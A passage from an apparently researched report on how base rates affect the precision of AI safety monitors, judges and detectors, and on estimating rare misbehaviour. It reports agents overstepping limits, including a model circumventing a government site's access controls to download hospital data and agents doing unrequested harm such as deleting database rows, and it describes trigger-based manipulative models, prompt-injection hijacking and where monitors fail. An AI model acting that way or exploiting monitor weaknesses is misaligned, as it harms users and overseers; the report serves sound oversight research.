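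*HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for models that check whether citations are genuine, gives a case where, if 2% of citations are bad, GPT-5.1 has a precision of 4.0%, so about 24 of every 25 citations it flags are genuine. The 2% is a rough estimate because published counts are of affected papers, such as 53 of 4,841 at one conference, while the checker judges individual citations, a smaller share of which are bad. People who monitor agents likewise have to distinguish the share of transcripts that contain sabotage from the share of actions that are sabotage.

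### Judges that look for hidden manipulation

In *Unknown Unknowns*, Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026) tested judges on ten kinds of manipulation that a chatbot might hide in its answers, including product placement, invented consensus, emotional pressure and insecure code. They set up small language models to manipulate the user when a question touched on a trigger topic and to answer normally otherwise. This gave them about 200 manipulative and 200 clean answers for each kind of manipulation.

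Each judge read the answers under two different prompts. One described the kind of manipulation to look for, and the other asked about manipulation in general.

| Judge | Kind described: clean answers flagged | Manipulation missed | Precision at 1% | Kind not described: clean answers flagged | Manipulation missed | Precision at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 12% | 8% | 19% | 20% | 4% |
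| GPT-5.4 | 11% | 18% | 7% | 10% | 27% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15% | 7% | 6% | 66% | 2% | 1.5% |
| o3 | 10% | 22% | 7% | 3% | 52% | 14% |

(The precisions are calculations from Srivastav and colleagues' average error rates.)

When told what to look for, GPT-4.1 caught 88% of manipulative answers and flagged 10% of clean ones, so about 90% of its flags on the balanced test set were correct. If only 100 of 10,000 answers were manipulative, the same rates would produce 88 correct flags and 990 false ones, so only about 8% of its flags would be correct.

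Without a description, Claude Opus 4 flagged most of the clean answers, so its flag raises the probability of manipulation only from 1% to 1.5%. In the same condition, OpenAI's o3 missed more than half of the manipulation but rarely flagged a clean answer, and its flags would be right more often than any other judge's in the table.

GPT-5.4 is the newest of these judges, though OpenAI has since released stronger models. Srivastav and colleagues cite it as evidence that more capable models don't solve the problem. Without a description, its F1 score was 0.75, slightly below GPT-4.1's 0.77. But GPT-5.4 raised about half as many false alarms. At a base rate of 1%, its precision would be 7%, compared with 4% for GPT-4.1, an improvement if reviewers have little time.

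F1 is misleading in another of their comparisons. F1 rose for all three judges they tried when they put all ten descriptions in the prompt instead of none. The judges missed less but also flagged many more clean answers.

| Judge | F1, no description | F1, all ten descriptions | Precision at 1%, no description | Precision at 1%, all ten descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 4.1% | 3.1% |
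| GPT-5.4 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 6.9% | 3.8% |
| o3 | 0.57 | 0.71 | 13.9% | 4.9% |

A designer who chose between these prompts by F1 on the balanced test set would pick the one whose flags are wrong more often in real use. That could still be the right choice, since GPT-5.4's misses fell from 27% to 18%, but the F1 scores don't show that a larger share of the flags would be wrong.

Some of the apparent false alarms may be correct. Srivastav and colleagues labelled each answer for only one kind of manipulation, so a judge that noticed a different kind in a "clean" answer was marked wrong. For two of the ten kinds, human annotators also disagreed with one label in eight. Labelling errors matter far more when the event is rare. If 1% of the supposedly harmless cases in a test set are actually bad, a perfect judge will appear to have a false-positive rate of 1%, and its calculated precision at a base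 rate of 0.1% will be only 9%.

### Predicting misconduct before it happens

In *PreAct-Bench*, monitors have the harder task of predicting whether an agent will end up doing something wrong when each step so far looks defensible. Each case lists the steps the agent has taken towards some goal, such as running university admissions. GPT-5-mini wrote an ethical and an unethical version of each list, and the researchers cut the unethical version off before the first openly unethical step.

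| Monitor | Unethical cases missed | Precision at 8% |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-27B | 14% | 35% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 27% | 89% |
| GPT-5.4 | 31% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B | 32% | 45% |
| Qwen3-8B, with reasoning | 45% | 83% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, with reasoning | 52% | 88% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 62% | 90% |

Under a standard the researchers call lenient, a monitor should miss at most 25% of unethical cases and have at least 70% precision. None of these monitors met it. Gemma3-27B missed few enough cases but raised too many false alarms, and the rest missed too many cases.

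The 8% base rate is the approximate share of malicious requests in collections of real chatbot conversations, so it measures harmful requests by people rather than harmful actions by agents. The researchers acknowledge this but used it as the closest figure they could find. The true rate for agents is probably much lower, and the results depend heavily on it. Qwen3-30B-A3B's figures imply a false-positive rate of roughly 0.8%. At a base rate of 0.1%, its precision would be about 9% instead of 89%.

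### When a test finds no false alarms

GPT-5.4's precision of 100% means that it flagged none of the roughly 1,000 harmless cases in the test (a count estimated from the published rates). Its precision would stay at 100% at any base rate only if its true false-alarm rate were zero, and one test of this size can't establish that.

If the true false-positive rate is *f*, the chance of no false alarms in 1,000 independent cases is (1 − *f*)^1000. This chance is 5% when *f* is 0.3%. So with 95% confidence, the test rules out only false-positive rates above 0.3%. (In general, the limit after *n* cases without a false alarm is about 3/*n*.)

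Whether 0.3% is low enough depends on the base rate. GPT-5.4 caught 69% of the unethical cases. At a base rate of 8%, a false-positive rate of 0.3% would still give a precision of 95%. At 0.1%, the calculation is

posterior odds = (1/999) × (0.692/0.003) ≈ 0.23

which is a precision of about 19%. The test is therefore compatible with any precision from 19% to 100% when 1 case in 1,000 is bad.

To show that precision is at least 50% at this base rate, the researchers would need about 4,300 harmless cases without a false alarm, and to show that it is at least 90%, about 39,000. Harmless cases are easy to collect, and a person would have to check only those the monitor flagged. But the result would apply only to harmless cases like those in the test. GPT-5-mini wrote all of the cases in PreAct-Bench, and real agents may do odd but innocent things that it wouldn't include.

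### Ranking detectors when attacks are rare

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, by Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), varies the base rate more thoroughly. An attacker can hijack an agent by planting instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads. The researchers tested several detectors on 831 hijacked and 825 harmless runs from AgentDrift, a collection of synthetic transcripts, then recalculated the results for base rates from 1% to 10%.

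One of the detectors was AlignmentCheck, a prompt released by Meta. It has a language model check whether each of an agent's actions serves a goal the user didn't set. The others were simpler programs trained on AgentDrift.

| Detector | AUROC | Average precision at 10% | Average precision at 1% | Precision of flags at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier that counts words | 0.999 | 0.996 | 0.975 | 100% (at least 77%) |
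| Neural network that reads the sequence of tools | 0.936 | 0.699 | 0.265 | 24% |
| Regression on tools and behaviour | 0.879 | 0.523 | 0.156 | 8% |
| AlignmentCheck, using Llama 3.3 70B | 0.856 | 0.338 | 0.048 | 7% |
| Regression on behaviour only | 0.830 | 0.403 | 0.098 | 5% |
| AlignmentCheck, using Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.817 | 0.287 | 0.038 | 5% |

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen hijacked run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so it doesn't depend on the base rate. Average precision summarises precision over all possible thresholds and changes with the base rate. The last column uses one fixed threshold, or AlignmentCheck's own rule for when to flag a run.

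Even with an AUROC of 0.879, that detector raises 12 false alarms for every real one when 2% of runs are hijacked. AUROC can also give the worse detector a higher score. AlignmentCheck with Llama has a higher AUROC than the regression on behaviour, but its average precision is lower at both base rates in the table, and only half as high at 1%. AUROC gives equal weight to every part of the ranking, but when attacks are rare, what matters is how many harmless runs score as high as the most suspicious attacks.

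*HALLMARK* claims that a benchmark will rank tools in the same order at any base rate. That is true if the benchmark ranks them by precision at fixed thresholds, because precision increases with the likelihood ratio at every base rate. It is also true if the benchmark ranks them by AUROC, which doesn't depend on the base rate. But rankings by F1, accuracy or average precision can change with the base rate.

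### The harmless cases also change

The word-counting classifier raised no false alarms in 825 harmless runs, but it had learned how the generator of AgentDrift wrote its transcripts. For example, "2026" appeared in 74% of ordinary harmless training runs and only 5% of hijacked ones. Abbasi and colleagues also give the lower limit on the classifier's precision, 77%, for the reason explained above. On AgentDojo, a collection of recorded agent runs, the same classifier did no better than chance. Recalculating its precision for a different base rate could not have revealed this failure, which came from a change in the transcripts.

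AlignmentCheck did much better on AgentDojo, but its false-positive rate was unstable. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, it flagged 4% of harmless runs in AgentDojo and 31% in AgentDrift. At a base rate of 2%, these rates give precisions of 32% and 5%. So the same model and prompt can look fairly useful or nearly useless, depending on which harmless runs the tester uses.

False-positive rates also differ between collections of ordinary conversations. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) set the thresholds of several monitors so that each flagged 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot. On a similar collection, LMSYS-Chat, the same thresholds flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of harmless prompts. Thresholds set to flag 1% of harmless prompts from LMSYS-Chat flagged only 0.2% to 0.5% of those from WildChat.

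If a monitor catches 90% of bad cases and the base rate is 0.1%, a rise in its false-positive rate from 1% to 3.6% lowers its precision from 8% to 2%. Language may explain part of the difference in false-positive rates, since 79% of the LMSYS-Chat prompts were in English, compared with 46% of the WildChat prompts. A few of the extra flags may also be correct, because Karne relied on automatic filters to keep harmful prompts out of both collections, and the filters may have missed some.

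The bad cases can also change. Karne's main experiment used 647 harmful requests, each worded indirectly, directly and bluntly. Google's Gemma-4-31B model answered 340 of the indirect versions and 12 of the blunt ones. The monitors were also worse at recognising indirect requests. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, flagged 94% of the blunt requests, 15% of the indirect ones, and 4% of the indirect ones that Gemma answered.

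At a false-positive rate of 1%, Llama Guard 3's flags have a likelihood ratio of 94 for blunt requests and 4 for the indirect requests that get a harmful answer. A designer who measured the true-positive rate on blunt requests would badly overestimate the precision of flags on indirect ones, even with the correct base rate and false-positive rate.

### Balanced accuracy and other summary scores

Some common scores change with the base rate even if the monitor's error rates stay the same. The table shows the scores for the monitor in the earlier example, which flags 90% of bad transcripts and 1% of harmless ones.

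| Score | Half of transcripts bad | 1 in 1,000 bad |
|---|---|---|
| True-positive rate | 90% | 90% |
| False-positive rate | 1% | 1% |
| Balanced accuracy | 94.5% | 94.5% |
| Accuracy | 94.5% | 99.0% |
| Precision | 98.9% | 8.3% |
| F1 | 0.94 | 0.15 |
| Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance) | 0.89 | 0.15 |

F1 depends on the share of cases that are bad, which can produce odd results. In PreAct-Bench, the tiny model Qwen3-0.6B has an F1 of 0.667 in all five subject areas, the same score a monitor would get by flagging everything when half the cases are bad. GPT-4o's average is lower, at 0.613. If 8% of cases were bad, flagging everything would give an F1 of 0.15, while GPT-4o's F1 would stay the same in the four areas where it raised no false alarms.

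Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend using balanced accuracy to choose a judge that will compare how often different models misbehave. This score is the average of the true-positive rate and the share of harmless cases that the judge correctly leaves unflagged, so it doesn't depend on the base rate.

Their argument is simple. If a model misbehaves at a true rate *x*, the judge will flag a share

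*y* = TPR × *x* + FPR × (1 − *x*)

of its outputs, where TPR and FPR are the judge's true-positive and false-positive rates. If two models' true rates differ by *d*, their flagged shares differ by (TPR − FPR) × *d*. An imperfect judge therefore shrinks every difference by the factor TPR − FPR, known as *Youden's J*, so the best judge is the one with the highest J. Balanced accuracy is (J + 1)/2 and always ranks judges in the same order. In 100,000 simulated comparisons, it picked the best of three judges 75% of the time, compared with 68% for accuracy and 62% for F1.

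Balanced accuracy is a good way to compare models when misbehaviour is fairly common, but a poor guide for choosing a monitor for rare events. Collot and colleagues give an example with two judges and a labelled set in which 8.3% of cases are bad. Judge A catches 76% of bad cases and flags 14.5% of harmless ones. Judge B catches 57% and flags 7.5%. A has the higher balanced accuracy, 0.81 to B's 0.75. At these rates, in a million transcripts with 1,000 bad ones, A would catch about 190 more bad transcripts than B and raise about 70,000 more false alarms.

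Balanced accuracy stays the same if the true-positive and false-positive rates both rise by one percentage point. In that million transcripts, those increases would add 10 detected cases and 9,990 false alarms, so balanced accuracy gives one detected case the same weight as 999 false alarms. An operator might accept that ratio to prevent a catastrophe, but should do so deliberately.

Balanced accuracy can even choose the wrong judge for comparing models, because J measures how much a difference shrinks but not how much random variation hides it. When misbehaviour is rare, most of that variation comes from false alarms. Consider one judge with rates of 90% and 10%, and another with rates of 70% and 0.1%. The first has the higher balanced accuracy, 0.90 to 0.85. But at a base rate of about 0.1%, the second needs only about a fortieth as many transcripts to detect the same small difference between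 two models. (The number needed is proportional to *y*(1 − *y*)/J².)

Collot and colleagues mostly miss this problem in their simulations because they used true rates between 1% and 50% and judges with error rates anywhere from 0 to 100%. They also advise looking at the two error rates separately. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) also finds that, for rare violations, the false-positive rate affects the relative error in a measured rate more than the true-positive rate does.

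### Whose neglect is it?

These calculations are good evidence about how designers handle base rates. Abbasi and colleagues examined eleven evaluations of detectors for compromised or malfunctioning agents. In test sets that contained both normal and abnormal runs, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of cases, and none of the evaluations varied that share. The search was not systematic, so it may have missed better work. Still, a reader who took the published precision or F1 as a forecast for real use would usually expect far too much. Evaluations that report both error rates, such as Yang and colleagues' AutoMonitor-Bench, at least let readers recalculate precision for rarer misbehaviour themselves.

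The recalculated scores are also good evidence about pipelines. At a base rate of 1%, a flag needs a likelihood ratio of 99 to be right half the time. When Srivastav and colleagues told GPT-4.1 what to look for, its flags had a ratio of about 9. If an operator sent all of those flags to a human reviewer, most would be false alarms, however well GPT-4.1 understands probability.

But low recalculated precision can't show that the judge itself neglects base rates. Half the answers in GPT-4.1's test were manipulative, so 50% was the correct prior. If the answers contained only weak evidence of manipulation, an ideal judge that flagged every answer it considered more likely manipulative than not could have had the same error rates.

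If someone told this judge that the base rate was 1%, it would flag only the cases whose evidence had a likelihood ratio above 99. It would catch fewer bad cases and raise far fewer false alarms. The recalculation keeps the detection and false-alarm rates from the test, so it assumes that the judge won't adjust. That is reasonable if the operator uses the same prompt and never mentions the base rate, but it means that the method assumes base-rate neglect and can't detect it.

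High precision isn't evidence that a judge uses the base rate, either. GPT-5.4 flagged no harmless cases in PreAct-Bench and missed 31% of the unethical ones, although half the cases were unethical. It may have treated misconduct as rare, or it may just tend not to flag an agent that hasn't yet done anything wrong. Changing the base rate in the prompt, as proposed earlier, would help separate these explanations.

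## Measuring rare behaviour in deployed systems

The precisions in the previous section depend on assumed base rates of 0.1% to 8%. To know how likely a flag is to be correct, an operator needs the base rate in its own traffic. AI companies have published a few relevant figures, but most are hard to interpret.

### What the companies report

The estimates in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) concern ChatGPT users who may be in distress.

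| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Possible suicidal thoughts, planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Possible emotional over-attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

(In the second row, the figure for users counts only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the figure for messages also counts implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.)

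The measured rate depends heavily on whether the unit is users or messages. The figure for psychosis or mania is seven times higher for users than for messages, presumably because a user can send many messages in a week and counts even if only a few of them show signs of illness.

OpenAI warns that such rare events are hard to measure and that its estimates may change materially. It compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects 1 person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. The estimated rate of psychosis or mania in messages is also 1 in 10,000, or 0.01%. If the detection system wrongly flagged 1 harmless message in 10,000, false alarms alone would produce that rate. Ruling out a false-alarm rate that high with 95% confidence would require testing the system on about 30,000 harmless messages and getting no false alarms. OpenAI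 gives no error rates for the system, so readers can't tell how much false alarms contribute to these figures.

Anthropic has published error rates for a monitor in Claude Code, its programming agent. Claude Code can ask the user to approve each command before it runs. In "auto mode", the default for new sessions on several plans since August 2026, a Claude model checks the agent's riskier actions instead and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. According to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, this monitor wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions sampled from Anthropic employees' real work. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone dangerously beyond what the user authorised.

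At these rates, a block has a likelihood ratio of about 208, far higher than for most of the judges in the previous section. Even so, only 17% of blocks would be correct if 1 action in 1,000 were dangerous, and only 2% if 1 in 10,000 were.

Neither error rate is certain. The miss rate is based on only 52 dangerous actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic found these actions because an employee refused them or someone flagged them later. The sample leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, and the monitor may miss a larger share of those. The reported false-positive rate could be too high, because some of the blocks may have been justified. A rate of 0.4% in 10,000 is about 40 blocks, and if Anthropic counted them all as mistakes when ten were justified, the true rate would be about 0.3%.

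Companies seldom publish the share of flags that prove correct. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a related figure for Claude Code sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged. A model graded each session for how much harm the agent did and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 2.4% of flagged auto-mode sessions and 6.3% of flagged sessions in which the user approved actions by hand. More than 93% of flagged sessions in each group therefore contained no harm of this kind, although some may have contained milder harm.

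Anthropic treats the difference between 2.4% and 6.3% as evidence that auto mode prevents harm. That conclusion also requires knowing how often each kind of session gets flagged, which Anthropic doesn't report. If auto-mode sessions were flagged 2.6 times as often as the others, serious harm would be equally common in both kinds of session.

Anthropic also reports that about 10% of sessions at one customer, Gusto, included a block. It calls this evidence that the monitor is "doing real work", but false alarms alone could produce the same figure. If the monitor checks 26 actions in a typical session and wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless ones, about 10% of sessions will include a block even if the agent never does anything dangerous.

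Anthropic's search for break-ins by its models, described at the start, had a far lower yield. Its first pass escalated 1.9% of transcripts, and those contained four serious incidents.

### Incident counts without a denominator

Other disclosures are lists of cases. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that, by mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 incidents of its AI agents misbehaving. The count comes without the number of agent runs, so the rate can't be calculated from it. Nineteen incidents would be about 1 in 1,000 if there were 20,000 runs, and about 1 in 10 million if there were 200 million.

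The 19 incidents are also only those that OpenAI found and chose to publish. The four it added that week all happened in June, and it learned of three of them only in August or September. In one, a model got around the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital data. The AI model grading the task didn't consistently mark this behaviour as a problem. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning (training by reward) and evaluation traffic, so the count may rise even if its agents behave no worse than before.

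Incident counts are also unreliable for comparing models or companies. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, includes 24 incidents from public documents. Thirteen come from Anthropic's report on testing Claude Mythos Preview, seven from its report on Opus 4.7, one from its report on Opus 4.6, and three from OpenAI. METR included every incident that the documents described in enough detail, so a company that discloses more will have more entries.

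The number of unpublished cases may be much larger. OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes in September 2026, according to an Axios report quoted by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. But an episode under examination is closer to a flag than to a confirmed case, so nobody can add these episodes to the 19 without knowing how many are real cases.

### Estimating the base rate with the judge

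An operator needs the base rate to interpret its judge's flags. There are too many transcripts for people to read, so the operator usually estimates the base rate by running the judge over them and counting the flags. The estimate therefore includes the judge's errors.

Comparing two such estimates may not reveal those errors. On its alignment blog, OpenAI describes having five of its models each write new final replies to about 100,000 public conversations, then using a judge to look for 19 kinds of misbehaviour in the conversations. It compared the resulting rates with its best estimates for private use, which came from at least about 200,000 conversations per model. Similar rates would be a good sign that public conversations can stand in for private ones, but if the same judge produced both sets of figures, its false alarms could inflate both by the same amount.

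A correction for this problem comes from medical screening, where Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978. It rearranges the earlier formula for the share of cases that a judge flags, with *p* as the true base rate:

flag rate = TPR × *p* + FPR × (1 − *p*)

Subtracting FPR from both sides leaves

flag rate − FPR = (TPR − FPR) × *p*

and dividing by (TPR − FPR) gives the *Rogan-Gladen correction*:

*p* = (flag rate − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

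Suppose a judge with a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1% flags 1.2% of transcripts. The estimated base rate is (1.2 − 1) ÷ (90 − 1), or about 0.22%. An operator who used the flag rate as the base rate would get a figure more than five times too high.

The formula is exact, but its result depends heavily on the false-positive rate.

| True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Estimated base rate |
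|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.8% | 0.45% |
| 90% | 1.0% | 0.22% |
| 90% | 1.2% | 0% |
| 90% | 1.3% | −0.11% |
| 80% | 1.0% | 0.25% |

Lowering the false-positive rate by 0.2 percentage points doubles the estimate, and raising it by the same amount reduces the estimate to zero. A negative estimate means that at least one input is wrong, because a base rate cannot be negative. Lowering the true-positive rate by 10 percentage points barely changes the estimate.

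Ordinary test sets are too small for estimating the base rate of rare behaviour from a judge's flag rate. If a judge flags 5 of 500 harmless transcripts, its measured false-positive rate is 1%, but the actual rate could plausibly be between 0.3% and 2.3%. If the judge flags 1.2% of real transcripts, the base rate could then be anywhere from zero to about 1%. Measuring a false-positive rate of 1% to within 0.1 percentage points takes about 38,000 harmless transcripts. But 50 bad transcripts are enough for the true-positive rate. If the judge catches 45 of them, its actual true-positive rate is probably between 78% and 97%. With the false-positive rate held at 1%, that range puts the estimated base rate between 0.21% and 0.26%.

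The harmless transcripts must also come from the same traffic, since false-positive rates vary so much between collections. But random transcripts from real use may include a few bad ones. If a tester assumes the whole sample is harmless, every flag will count as a false alarm, so the measured false-positive rate will equal the flag rate and the corrected estimate of the base rate will be zero. To avoid this, someone has to check the flagged transcripts.

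Once people do that, the operator no longer needs the false-positive rate. The flag rate multiplied by the precision is the share of all transcripts that are both bad and flagged, so

*p* = flag rate × precision ÷ TPR

In the example, about 17% of flags are real. If people checked 500 randomly chosen flags and found that share, the base rate would probably be between 0.18% and 0.27%. This is much better than the estimate from 500 harmless transcripts, for the same amount of reading. The estimate still relies on the true-positive rate from a test set, which may be too high if real misbehaviour is subtler than the test cases. Checking that rate directly would take a lot of reading, because only about 1 in 4,400 unflagged transcripts would be bad.

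### How Pinterest measures policy violations

The fullest published account of such a measurement comes from the image-sharing site Pinterest. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) estimates the share of each day's views that goes to content violating a given policy. A language model labels the content, but a random sample of views would contain too few violations for a precise estimate.

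Their solution is to sample suspicious content more often and then correct for it. Pinterest already has classifiers that give each item a risk score. An item's chance of selection is proportional to its views multiplied by its score (plus a tiny constant, so that every item has some chance). After the language model labels the sample, each item counts in inverse proportion to its chance of selection. If two items have the same number of views but one was ten times as likely to be chosen, that item counts a tenth as much as the other.

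In Pinterest's daily use, samples drawn with this method contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples of the same size drawn by views alone. A poor risk score makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. When Dobi and colleagues made the scores much less informative in a simulation, the margin of error grew by 63% while the average error stayed below 0.3% of the true value.

This requires knowing each item's chance of selection. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026), OpenAI's judges instead look through ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood worsens. These conversations are about twice as likely as others to contain violations of OpenAI's rules for its models. Searching them is a sensible way to find unfamiliar problems, which is Sheahan's aim, but it can't show how common those problems are because it leaves out every failure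 that the user didn't mind.

Sampling can't correct the language model's own errors, however. Suppose 0.1% of views are violations, and the model catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless views. In a million views, it will correctly flag 900 of the 1,000 violations and wrongly flag 999 harmless views. The measured prevalence will be 0.19%, which is 90% too high. If the model caught only half of the violations, the estimate would be just 50% too high, because the missed violations would offset more of the false ones.

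Dobi and colleagues therefore put most of their checking effort into harmless content. For the Rogan-Gladen estimate, they give the approximate formula

variance of *p* ≈ [Var(flag rate) + *p*² × Var(TPR) + (1 − *p*)² × Var(FPR)] ÷ (TPR − FPR)²

where each variance on the right is the uncertainty in one of the measured rates. When *p* is 0.1%, *p*² is one millionth and (1 − *p*)² is almost 1. Uncertainty about the true-positive rate hardly matters, while uncertainty about the false-positive rate carries over almost in full. Only harmless items can reduce it, and it takes many of them to measure a very low rate.

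By default, Pinterest publishes the uncorrected figure internally. It applies the correction when the false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence, or when the model's labels drift too far from human ones. In the example above, the false-positive rate is over half the measured prevalence, well above that threshold. Outsiders can't tell how often the rate crosses the threshold, because Pinterest keeps its prevalence figures confidential.

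The human labels also contain errors. Pinterest compared single reviewers, groups of three reviewers and several language models on a set of items that experts had labelled. On one policy, GPT-5.4's false-positive rate was 2.7 percentage points lower than a single reviewer's, so the reviewer must have wrongly flagged at least 2.7% of the harmless items. If that rate held for ordinary content with a prevalence of 0.1%, nearly all the items a single reviewer flagged would be harmless. The rate is probably lower for ordinary content, since test sets like this tend to include many borderline items. This is a good reason to measure error rates on a sample from real traffic, as Pinterest does.

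### When labelling errors cancel

A judge can also get the base rate right by accident. In the Pinterest example, a judge that flagged 1 view in 1,000 at random would report the correct prevalence of 0.1% but miss almost every violation.

Kotte (2026), in *Two Wrongs, No Right*, found a less extreme case. Three small open models labelled 500 tweets, 43.0% of which were hate speech according to the reference labels. One of the models, Zephyr, also labelled 43.0% of the tweets as hate speech, but only because its errors cancelled out. It missed 31.6% of the hateful tweets and wrongly labelled 23.9% of the others as hateful, which is about 68 errors of each kind.

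With these error rates, the false positives and false negatives cancel only when the true share is about 43%. If 1% of tweets were hateful, Zephyr would label about 24% as hateful. A researcher who checked only that Zephyr's total was right on the test set, then used it on ordinary tweets, would overestimate the share of hate speech about 24-fold.

The other two models had larger errors in one direction. Mistral put the share of hate speech at 75.2% and Qwen at 70.6%, both further off than Zephyr's estimate, but they missed only 5.1% and 6.5% of hateful tweets. The accuracy of the total is therefore a poor basis for choosing between annotators. Kotte recommends checking both error rates on a sample with reliable labels. These models are old and small, but the same arithmetic applies to any judge.

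Labelling errors can also distort comparisons, such as whether a new model misbehaves more often than the old one. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) used 18 language models to label texts for 37 tasks from published social science studies, then tested 2,361 hypotheses on those labels. Even with the best models, about 31% of the tests led to the wrong conclusion, most often because the errors hid a real difference.

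Statistical corrections brought the rate of false discoveries down to the intended level but raised the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points. For avoiding false discoveries, 100 human labels worked better than 100,000 labels from a language model. A correction can remove a judge's bias on average, but the estimate may still be too uncertain to detect the difference an operator cares about.

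### The people who receive the flags

All of these checks rely on people to recognise the rare bad case, and people often miss it. The classic evidence is a laboratory study of visual search, motivated by airport security and medical imaging. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) found that volunteers missed about 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and about 30% when 1% of images did.

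A large experiment on AI oversight supports the same conclusion. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with Claude Code in a test environment. Partway through each session, one of the usual permission requests showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including all but six of those the testers refused. Testers refused the dangerous command about 17% of the time when it appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of the time after 50 or more earlier requests.

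The decline could come from fatigue or from learning that requests are nearly always harmless. Either way, the testers' error was the opposite of base-rate neglect. They relied too much on the base rate and gave too little weight to the command itself, which most of those who approved it probably hadn't read. A long run of harmless requests is a good reason to expect another, but a clearly dangerous command is strong enough evidence to outweigh that expectation.

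The experiment may exaggerate how careless people are, since the testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose. It also measured only misses. Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands, so the results don't show which of the two makes better decisions overall.

Anthropic also points out that real users approve 97% of these requests, and suggests that many do so by reflex. The approval rate is weak evidence for that, because a perfectly careful user would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. Users' efforts to avoid the requests are stronger evidence. About 62% of users have either turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. This fits Axelsson's prediction that people stop attending to alarms that are usually false, though some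 users may just prefer speed to safety.

People can also trust a flag too much. The clearest evidence is from medicine, where almost half of the students and doctors in the Harvard study took a positive test for a rare disease as near proof of illness. Researchers studying AI advice use the term *over-reliance* for a similar tendency to accept a system's suggestion without weighing other relevant information.

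Mikhaylova, Turchi and colleagues, in *Bayesian reasoning for overcoming over-reliance in AI-assisted decision making*, propose treating over-reliance as a form of base-rate neglect, in which people mistake a system's reliability for the probability that its suggestion is correct. A reviewer who knows that a monitor catches 90% of bad transcripts would then conclude that a flagged transcript is 90% likely to be bad, when the correct figure for the monitor in the report's first example is 8%.

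They cite, as indirect support, experiments in which people became less confident after using an unreliable system but followed its suggestions just as often. Kahneman and Tversky's psychology students similarly relied on a sketch they had little faith in to predict Tom W.'s field of study. In both cases, people doubted the evidence but did not move towards the base rate as they should have.

Mikhaylova and colleagues designed an interface to counter this but have not yet tested it. The user first estimates the probability without help. The interface then shows the AI's suggestion and the AI's error rates, calculates the posterior probability with Bayes' rule, and lets the user move a slider to see how the result depends on the prior. Asking for the user's own judgment first reduces over-reliance in some studies, but it can also make people ignore good advice.

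The proposal fits a reviewer who believes every flag, but it fits less well when someone ignores details that the AI couldn't see, because those details are evidence, not a base rate. It also doesn't explain why people trust a monitor that raises no alarm. When 1 transcript in 1,000 is bad, an unflagged one is almost certainly harmless, so a reviewer who skips it is using the base rate correctly. The interface also needs a prior, and a person reviewing AI agents usually has no source for one except the monitor's own flags.

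## Adjusting scores, thresholds and review stages for the base rate

An operator that has estimated the base rate in its own traffic can correct the judge's scores, move the threshold for flagging, or add another stage of review without retraining the judge.

### Correcting a score for a new base rate

Suppose a judge's scores are calibrated on a balanced test set, so that 95% of the transcripts it scores at 0.95 are bad. By Bayes' rule, such a score combines the base rate of the test set with the evidence in the transcript:

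score odds = tuning prior odds × likelihood ratio

In real use the evidence is the same, but the prior is different:

corrected odds = deployment prior odds × likelihood ratio

Dividing the second equation by the first removes the likelihood ratio, which nobody knows. The result is the *prior-shift correction*:

corrected odds = score odds × (deployment prior odds ÷ tuning prior odds)

A score of 0.95 corresponds to odds of 19 to 1. The prior odds are 1 to 1 in the balanced set and 1 to 999 at a base rate of 0.1%. The corrected odds are therefore 19 to 999, a probability of about 1.9%.

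The correction doesn't change the ranking, so a team that reads the 50 most suspicious transcripts each week will read the same 50 with or without it. It matters when the operator flags every transcript that scores above a fixed probability, or when a reviewer treats the score as a literal probability.

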